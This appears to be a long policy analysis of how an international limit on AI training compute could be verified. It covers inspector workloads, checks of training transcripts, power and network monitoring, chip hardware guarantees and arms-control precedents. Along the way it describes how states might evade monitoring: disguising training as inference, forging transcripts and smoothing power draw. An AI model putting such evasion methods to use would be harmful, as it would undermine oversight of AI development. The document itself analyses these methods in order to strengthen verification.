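A large training run could start and finish between inspections, even if inspectors visited more often than the IAEA does. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. At that rate, evenly spaced visits to a site with 100,000 H100s would be more than five months apart. Running at 40% of peak speed, the chips could complete five training runs of 10^26 FLOP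 in that time, and even monthly visits would leave enough time for one.

### Feasibility on paper

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues rated ten verification methods by how much more research each needed. They placed inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers in the middle, because the expertise existed but nobody had decided what standards to check. The ratings were their own estimates, based on a literature review and informal interviews with experts, and they described their work as an initial step.

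Ansari is more optimistic in an April 2026 survey, which rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". On-site inspection is the only verification mechanism that gets the top rating outright. Ansari cites an earlier assessment by Barnett and colleagues, who saw no technological hurdle to periodic data center inspections, but he says inspections take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

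The rating is believable for counting machines in a building, but catching a state that is trying to deceive inspectors is much harder. Ansari himself reports a four-level scheme for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the highest level, which is meant to detect active deception through short-notice visits, hardware attestation, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues call the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

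### Thirty inspectors at Votkinsk

Inspectors can be stationed at a site continuously. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried an SS-20, a missile the treaty had banned. Soviet inspectors monitored a factory in Utah in the same way. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who describe the case, report that the Americans stayed for thirteen years.

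American inspectors could monitor the Votkinsk missile factory from its gate, without knowing what happened inside, because a finished missile is large and had to leave by road. Watching a data center's gate would not show what its chips computed, so inspectors would need to monitor the computing itself, at least in outline. That would be more intrusive than anything the Americans did at Votkinsk's gate.

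It also took a lot of people. If all thirty inspectors stayed all year, they spent nearly 11,000 days there, more than three-quarters of the days that the IAEA's inspectors now spend in the field worldwide each year. Placing thirty inspectors at each of the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI listed in November 2026 would take almost 3,000 people, about ten times the IAEA's core group. Smaller teams with good instruments might be enough.

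### What earlier treaties chose

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues published an analysis at Uppsala University that opens with the example of Votkinsk. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to examine what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in treaties between two parties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an international institution only 4.9% of the time. In treaties with more parties, institutions did the inspecting 47.4% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

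The historical support for this is weaker than claimed, since institutions carried out fewer than half of the inspections in multilateral treaties. If the first compute limit were a deal between the United States and China, the same figures suggest that each country's inspectors would check the other, as at Votkinsk.

A second finding is that international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337-facility network of the CTBTO, the organization that monitors for nuclear explosions. On this basis, Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an AI inspectorate should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspection as a backup. The monitoring would use data from power grids, chip exports, cloud services and voluntary company disclosures. Inspectors would visit when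 something looked wrong or a state asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

The database records what treaties provided for, so it cannot show whether remote monitoring caught more violations. Institutions may have used remote monitoring more simply because they watch fixed sites for decades. The better argument for remote monitoring is that someone or something has to record computation as it happens, and instruments can do this at far more sites than resident inspectors can.

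Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. They say states have tended not to request challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits on suspicion of a violation, when the suspect has a powerful ally. The IAEA's experience with special inspections supports an automatic rule, which would spare officials from having to make an accusation. But the rule needs a reliable signal, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would wrongly indicate AI training. An inspectorate that sent teams out on false alarms every week would soon lose either its funding or states' cooperation.

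Hiring AI inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart, the OPCW, at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior machine learning engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have fewer well-paid alternatives, while AI companies would want to hire the people sent to inspect them. The OPCW also loses expertise because it makes inspectors leave after seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise an AI inspectorate to learn from this.

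Paying 275 inspectors $500,000 each would cost about $138 million a year. That is a lot for an inspectorate (the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2014 was 131 million euros) but little compared with the cost of the data centers. Most of the team would not need such high salaries, because technicians can count servers, check seals and run attestation software. The high salaries would go to specialists who can read a training log and tell whether it is genuine.

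## Verifying what counted chips have computed

Inspectors can remeasure plutonium, but they can't measure a computation after it has finished, so they depend on records made while the chips were running. The same H100 can be used in one day for answering customers' questions, running a climate simulation and training a forbidden model, so the records have to distinguish these uses. At each registered site, inspectors need to know whether the operator did the work it declared and whether the chips did anything else.

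### Shavit's scheme for checking training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that much of the later work builds on. It relies on the one trace that training does leave, the model itself. In a large run, developers split the model's parameters, also known as weights, among many chips. Each piece contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on all the training so far, so a different run would be extremely unlikely to produce the same piece. The scheme works as follows:

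1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies its piece of the model into the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the piece, a short number that serves as a fingerprint. In practice nobody can find a different piece with the same hash or work out the piece from the hash. The chip keeps the hash where the operator cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints.
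3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that explains it.
5. The verifier chooses a few stretches of the transcript and runs them again. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.
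6. Governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a stock of unregistered chips.

The random timing prevents an operator from swapping in a compliant model just before a snapshot. To protect the developer's secrets, the re-runs take place on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust and have cut off from outside networks. After accepting a transcript, the verifier can calculate the training compute from it.

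Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. A sampled chip reveals a forbidden run if it took part and saved at least one snapshot. Suppose the run uses a share r of all registered chips for T days, and each chip saves f snapshots a day on average. For a probability p of catching the run, inspectors need to sample about

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − r(1 − e^(−fT)))

chips during that time. Shavit's examples use a 30-day run, one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection. On those settings, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 39,000 H100s at full speed. If the register lists 20.2 million H100s, inspectors must sample about 1,270 chips a month, or 15,400 a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 chips a year, so 16 people could do it. To enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft, they would have to sample about 1.5 million chips a year, which would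 take around 1,500 inspectors.

An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more months to sample them. But the guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit. A snapshot from before the limit does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped training there. A verifier that wants to intervene earlier can set its own trigger at a fraction of the agreed limit.

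### Forged transcripts and runs that do not repeat exactly

Shavit assumes that a state with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, and relies on inspectors to spot the physical damage. He also needs chip makers to approve only firmware that saves snapshots, and that firmware has to find the model in memory even though different programs store it in different places. He had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and would exempt some chips from monitoring until someone found one. This is a serious gap because the guarantee would cover only the chips that an operator agreed to submit.

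Re-runs are also an inexact check. Two runs with the same data and settings diverge, partly because chips may add numbers in a varying order and round them slightly differently. The verifier therefore has to accept any result within a certain tolerance, and a forger can try to stay within it. Re-running only short stretches helps because the differences have little time to grow. Even so, researchers have constructed false transcripts that pass an early version of this test, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. A state that violated a treaty would be better placed than those forgers because it would have the true transcript to work from and might be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run.

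Shavit suggests several ways to make forgery harder. Developers would have to start every run from random numbers generated by an agreed method, so they could not present one long run as several short ones. Before training, they would log a hash of the data and settings. To fake a run, a developer would then have to commit to a false history before knowing when the snapshots would be taken or what they would contain. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method to future research, and in April 2026 Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

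Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme, though parts of it exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions open-source software from 2023 that can certify, in a limited way, which code and data produced a model. It also describes a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined to run safety tests on a model while keeping sensitive information confidential. Both show that the software can work when the parties cooperate, but detecting cheating by a government that controls the hardware is much harder.

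### Six layers that should fail for different reasons

In a working paper for RAND, an American research organization, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They draw on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and do not expect any one method to be safe from a determined state.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
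| --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip security features | Chips log traces of their own work | Existing chips are probably hackable |
| Off-chip network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Off-chip analog sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted chips re-run parts of the declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
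| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews of personnel | Verifiers look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence activities | States spy on one another | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to verify compliance on its own. A violator has to get past every layer in place. If each of the six had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a violation would go undetected about 1.6% of the time.

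Real layers would not be fully independent. Whistleblower programs and interviews can both fail if a government confines the secret to a small, closely watched group, and a state that can sabotage one kind of hardware may be able to sabotage another. The case for independence is strongest between the technical and personnel layers, because a state needs engineers to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this protection will weaken if AI takes over more of the work.

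They describe readiness qualitatively and give no dates. The personnel layers need no new technology and could provide some assurance at fairly short notice, although how much is unclear. The on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on research and infrastructure. They found that, as of early 2025, most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. Some of the missing experiments, mainly those on electricity, appeared in 2026.

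### Telling training from inference by the current

Training and inference use electricity differently because the chip works out corrections and updates the parameters only during training. Ansari cites an earlier study in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software used power, network traffic and measurements from inside the chips. However, the operators in that study were not trying to hide anything.

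Scher and Thiergart described two ways to use such measurements. A verifier can collect examples of permitted and forbidden work and train a program to distinguish them. Or it can record the measurements that the declared work produces on the operator's own chips and flag anything that doesn't match.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested the approach based on examples. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered 17 language models during training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. The program correctly separated training, inference and everything else 97% of the time, even for models it had no examples of. Training stood out mainly because the current dips briefly while the chip updates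 the parameters.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. They tested the program on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the program would catch disguises nobody has thought of yet.

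They compare their results with a study by Rahman and Tajdari, who used readings from the chips' own sensors to identify training. This worked about 98% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time against the hardest disguise. The operator's software reports these readings and could falsify them. A verifier that owns the probe avoids this problem, but needs physical access to the chips and a way to guard the equipment.

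In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson tested the approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the supply current of an H200 while it read prompts, generated text and idled, and set an alarm for any pattern that did not fit those recordings. During a day of testing, he hid 188 training episodes within declared inference. The alarm caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the alarm.

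One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate. If the rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands at once. But false alarms could also come at once, for example when the operator installs new software on every server. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Inspectors would therefore have to make new recordings for each new kind of declared work.

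A bad reference recording can also cause the monitor to miss hidden training. This may happen if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, and there may be no false alarms to reveal the problem. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the corrupted recordings.

### One meter for the whole building

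Monitoring every chip at a large site would require 100,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a meter on the building's power supply could replace them. The power draw of a large training run rises and falls about once a second because the chips usually pool their corrections after each batch. Inference power does not follow a regular cycle because requests start and finish at different times.

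The rhythm of a training run drifts as chips heat up or parts slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a sonar method that follows a drifting tone. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm in 1% of inference recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, or it will blur the rhythm.

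Only one of the eight disguises tested worked well. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, although observation over a full day still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93–267% more compute for the same result. If that held for larger models, a run that would normally take 10^26 FLOP would need 1.9 to 3.7 × 10^26, which would put the violator further over the limit and give inspectors more time.

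All this evidence comes from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to smooth out the building's power draw completely and so erase the rhythm. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also cause false alarms. The results justify a trial at a real data center, but a treaty could not rely on them yet.

### Accounting for operations

Under a total ban on training, showing that a site had trained a model would be enough to prove a violation. A compute limit allows runs below the limit, so verifiers must also find out how large each run was. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other sensors to estimate the total work the chips did, then check whether the declared work accounts for it. The gap between the estimated and declared work is the computational equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF), and it has the same weakness at a large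 facility.

A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Suppose sensors can measure this with a standard error of 1%. With the 5% false alarm rate and 95% detection rate used earlier for Rokkasho, the smallest reliably detectable amount of secret work is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a standard error of 3%, it is 1.2 × 10^26, more than an entire forbidden run under a limit of 10^26. (The percentages are illustrative. Baker and colleagues list the estimates behind such an account as an open research problem.)

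A violation is easier to detect if the training run is fast. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would use 29% of the site's computing in that period, which inspectors could easily detect even with a 3% error. The same run spread over a year would use about 8%, and inspectors relying on the yearly balance would miss it about one time in six. They could reduce the error by measuring each rack separately. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing does not matter much. The 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft is less than 0.1% of this site's yearly total, so inspectors could not enforce it with sensors of this kind.

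### Reinforcement learning looks partly like inference

None of the three experiments on electricity included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Generating the attempts is inference, as is answering a customer. The developer then uses the scored attempts to update the model, possibly on different chips. A probe on the chips that generate the attempts could therefore correctly indicate inference while those chips are contributing to a training run.

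A treaty would have to specify whether these operations count. By the earlier rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. Generation would make up a quarter of the total if the developer trained on every attempt once, and more if it discarded some.

Reinforcement learning also weakens Shavit's defense against forged transcripts. A developer cannot log a hash of all the training data in advance because the model produces the data during training, and Shavit saw no obvious way around this. The developer could log each batch of the model's attempts just before training on it, but would by then know how the run had gone so far, which might make forgery easier.

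Some chips still have to update the model, so a current probe could reveal that training was under way at the site. Estimating the size of the training run would require knowing which attempts went into it. Traffic records could help, because answers to customers leave the building, while attempts generated for training can stay inside. If a site declares a large amount of customer service but sends out few answers, the operator would need to explain the mismatch. The comparison is less useful for companies that run AI agents on internal work, since much of that output also stays inside.

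### Recording the traffic

Network taps could record which data the chips exchange and which data leave the site. Taps between individual chips would provide the most detail, but according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment that carries this traffic, because it is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips. Taps between servers or racks would be easier to add but would miss some of the communication. Any tap is of little use if the operator encrypts the traffic and withholds the key.

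*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes routing all of a data center's outside connections through a gateway that records everything entering or leaving. The gateway would compute a hash of each message's contents and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the originals. The verifier could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the original to a secure facility, which would re-run the declared computation and check that the result matched the recorded output.

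If the operator had misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported message. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles, which makes the method attractive for very large data centers. However, the operator would have to store all the traffic for as long as the agreement required.

An operator might also hide information in the timing of messages or in the technical details attached to them. The gateway would even out the timing and replace those details with random values that neither side could choose alone. Devices that split the light in an optical fiber would give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides could check each other without agreeing on a processor they both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as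 much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They have published a design but have not reported a working device.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving through the network, but it would not stop the run itself. It also depends on physical monitoring of the building, since someone could carry a model out on a memory card. An operator might also keep the forbidden model at the site and serve it to customers under the name of a permitted one. Re-running a sample of customer requests on the permitted model should reveal the switch, because its answers would differ. But inference does not always repeat exactly either, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the problem of exact re-runs to other researchers.

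### A supervisor for each chip

Measurements made inside a chip could in principle be more precise than any made outside it. The H100 already has counters for its own operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the chip's firmware can access them. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a compute meter and the weakest against a hostile operator.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced a more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a design in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations and enforce a limit without disclosing the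 developer's model or data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions that manufacturers would build into new chips and others for retrofitting.

A single supervisor is easier to protect than security features spread across the chip, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. The supervisor might also slow the chip, and Ansari found nothing published on how much. He describes an alternative by Petrie in which thousands of small blocks across the chip each track an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks back each other up, but each is more exposed to physical attack than a single supervisor would be.

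Neither design has been built yet. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. It would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### Who can trust the chip maker?

A government that distrusts its rival may also distrust the companies that design and make the rival's chips, and either government could pressure a company at home to build in a secret way of disabling the logs. Companies can also introduce security flaws by accident. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in the systems that Intel and AMD use to protect data and verify software. Manufacturers cannot repair some hardware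 flaws after production, so they might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Publishing the design of a chip's security features would let both sides look for weaknesses. Shavit gives the examples of OpenTitan, a Google project, and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to use. A published design does not prove that the factory followed it, so Baker and colleagues would also have experts take apart randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single checking technique provides enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

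There is a strong argument for verifying computation with devices separate from the AI chips, such as current probes and network taps. These devices are simpler than AI chips, their makers do not have to sacrifice security for speed, and each side can inspect their designs. Inspectors could also add them to many chips already in use.

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors at a data center could install the probes themselves, guard them, and choose which software the chips run during the reference recordings. An operator would then have much less opportunity to corrupt the recordings in the way Kimpson describes.

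## What inspections reveal beyond compliance

Most methods for checking what chips have computed require the operator to show inspectors something it would rather keep secret. Premise 4 therefore also depends on how much operators and governments are willing to reveal. Cold War negotiators had the same problem with missiles and sometimes found a way around it.

### Why states reject limits they both want

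Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. An arms race costs both sides a great deal, so both should prefer an agreement that leaves them in the same relative position for less money. Their explanation of why such agreements are rare has five steps:

1. Each side could gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so it will last only if the other side is likely enough to notice.
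2. Sometimes states can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections, because large warships took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards.
3. If watching from outside is not enough, the monitored state has to give the other side access.
4. Access also exposes things unrelated to the agreement, such as weak defenses, that would help the other side in a war or a renewed arms race.
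5. The other side cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. If it needs more access than the monitored state can safely give, there will be no agreement, even though both sides would have been better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman express the first step as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for delay, an agreement can hold if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates for the two sides together, G is the gain from successful cheating, and k is the cost of trying. With illustrative values of S = 40, G = 100, k = 4 and λ = 0.2, τ must be at least 0.25. If faster cheating raises λ to 0.3, τ must be at least 0.5. Suppose that any access that raises τ above 0.4 would reveal so much that the monitoring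 state would rather exploit that information than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible when λ is 0.2 but not when it is 0.3.

In the model, the two sides would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying. This result assumes they can share the savings in a way that satisfies both, which is doubtful if one of them expects AI to make it permanently dominant.

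Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the programs and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had something to hide.

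Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This does not mean that fear of espionage explains 40% of the failures to control arms. Other scholars consider domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the inspections they demand would be unsafe for the other side.

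### Where data centers fit

Nearly all military technology has civilian counterparts, but some is much easier to inspect than the rest. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more information unrelated to compliance when integration is high. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies in the study.

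| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are widely used in both sectors. They found five technologies in this category and only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

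Civilian and military nuclear programs are hard to tell apart because the same enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb. States still accepted intrusive inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the technology's few uses. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not mention any military risk beyond the civil nuclear program.

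Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because the signs of military use are hidden in source code and AI will have uses everywhere. However, they did not classify data centers, left out components such as microprocessors, and based their prediction on only five cases.

A compute limit avoids part of the problem because it applies to every large training run, whatever its purpose. In AMC Insights (2026), Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They conclude that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Under a compute limit, inspectors only have to determine how large the run was. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles so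 that nobody had to distinguish army trucks from civilian ones. That ban would also have eliminated civilian vehicles, just as a compute limit would rule out any useful model that needed a larger run.

Data centers are therefore easier to monitor than military AI in general, as long as verifiers can tell large training runs from small ones and from inference. But they are much more integrated than nuclear plants, since the same building may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency. This puts data centers somewhere between warships and the dead zone. For technologies like warships, states have relied on their own intelligence gathering or restricted where and when inspectors could go. After the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

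### What a monitor could learn

Some kinds of compliance evidence reveal much more than others. The table draws partly on *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada.

| Evidence | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | How much the site could compute | National computing capacity, and possible targets in a war |
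| Power readings | Whether training is under way | The pace of experiments and how often equipment fails |
| Network records | Whether the declared work explains the traffic | How the developer divides the work among chips |
| Training transcript | The size of the run | The model's design, its training data and the model itself |
| Site visit | Whether the declared chips are present | Security arrangements and which buildings do military work |

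Even a power meter can reveal something about a model's design. Suppose a rival knows from the register that a site is training on 30,000 H100s, and sees the power dip once a second as the chips finish each batch. At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations per batch. If the rival guesses that a batch contains 4 million tokens, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

1.2 × 10^19 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^6) = 5 × 10^11,

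or 500 billion parameters. The guess about the batch could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the estimate with it. But a rival that collected such readings for a year could also see how often the developer started new runs and how long they lasted.

Daley warns that AI will make these inferences easier. A rival could combine a short compliance report with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications. It could also store the data until it had better tools to analyze them. The monitored state would have to consider what its reports might reveal years later.

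### How nuclear inspectors limit what they see

INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can turn down a particular inspector. It can also keep especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises, where the agency may examine them but not take them away.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed restrictions. The state might cover a machine or keep inspectors out of part of a room to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help others build weapons. The restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from getting credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, so inspectors may need another way to check what is under the cover.

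These rules still depend on trust in the inspectors, who can remember what they saw. A neutral agency helps if both sides believe that it will report violations and keep everything else confidential. A state can lose that belief if inspections are infiltrated, as those run by a United Nations commission in Iraq were.

An information barrier reduces the need for trust. Researchers have developed the idea for nuclear warheads, whose radiation would reveal details of their design. A detector takes the measurement inside a closed case, a simple computer compares it with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or red lamp. The host has to be sure that the case does not leak or store data, and the inspector that the lamp would not turn green for an object that isn't a warhead. Both sides therefore need to examine the device, but whoever handles it last could tamper with it.

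Another way is to measure only what is needed to check compliance. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which American inspectors watched the factory gate at Votkinsk, banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two missiles looked identical from outside but had different warheads, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. The paper says AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. But the neutron measurements identified a banned missile rather than predicting harm, and a compute limit needs a similarly narrow measurement.

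### Yes-or-no answers about computation

Software could in principle act as an information barrier for training runs. Shavit's trusted cluster, for example, could re-run part of a training run and report only whether the result matched. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers. It would combine network taps with a closed auditing environment that controls what the verifier learns. Neither side would trust the other's processors, so the system would cross-check results.

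The working paper proposes replacing the cross-checks with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical. Such a proof lets an operator show that a statement about secret data is true, for instance that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing anything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the resulting certificate could be public, so nobody would have to trust an auditor. However, the proofs cover only declared runs, so verifiers would still need chip counts, power readings or traffic records to rule out undeclared ones.

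Some questions are too loosely defined for mathematical proof. Checking the MIRI draft's rule on approved training methods, for example, requires someone to read and understand the code. Baker and colleagues compare human auditors, AI auditors and tests with fixed code. An operator can examine a fixed test beforehand, but the test cannot follow up on something odd. A human can follow up but will remember the code. An AI auditor can also follow up, and the operator can wipe its memory afterward.

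*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an auditor of this kind. A language model inside a protected area of a processor reads the confidential files and answers the verifier's questions with "true" or "false". The system correctly separated compliant codebases from non-compliant ones in tests that included deliberately mismatched codebases. A cap on the number of questions limits disclosure to about 80 bits per session, so extracting a one-terabyte model would take 100 billion sessions.

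But 80 bits can still reveal a valuable secret. Ten yes-or-no questions can identify one value out of 1,024, so a verifier that chose its questions freely could work out roughly how many parameters a model has. The two sides would need to agree on the questions as well as their number. The protected area would also have to withstand attacks by a government with physical access to the processor.

Daley mentions recent work on "minimal disclosure", which measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks. He describes the tasks as bounded and says the results do not establish that a whole inspection system could keep its secrets from a hostile state, which nobody appears to have shown yet.

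### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections of suspicious sites a year. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

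Daley points out that each government based its number on a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. A country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but it was unclear how well this would work in practice. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes how opponents of a ban assumed muffling would work as well as possible and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the ban.

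Daley expects similar disputes over AI and examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Undeclared runs above that amount would be forbidden. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and could request managed access. This is a weaker deal than a cap, since both sides could keep building larger models and would gain only early warning. Daley thinks it is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, since a leader that expected one would have no reason to give warning.

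He argues that better monitoring can make this deal harder to reach, even if both sides want it. A government that fears espionage restricts access. That makes the other side less sure of compliance, and its domestic skeptics demand stricter verification. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this loop because the same analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the monitoring data.

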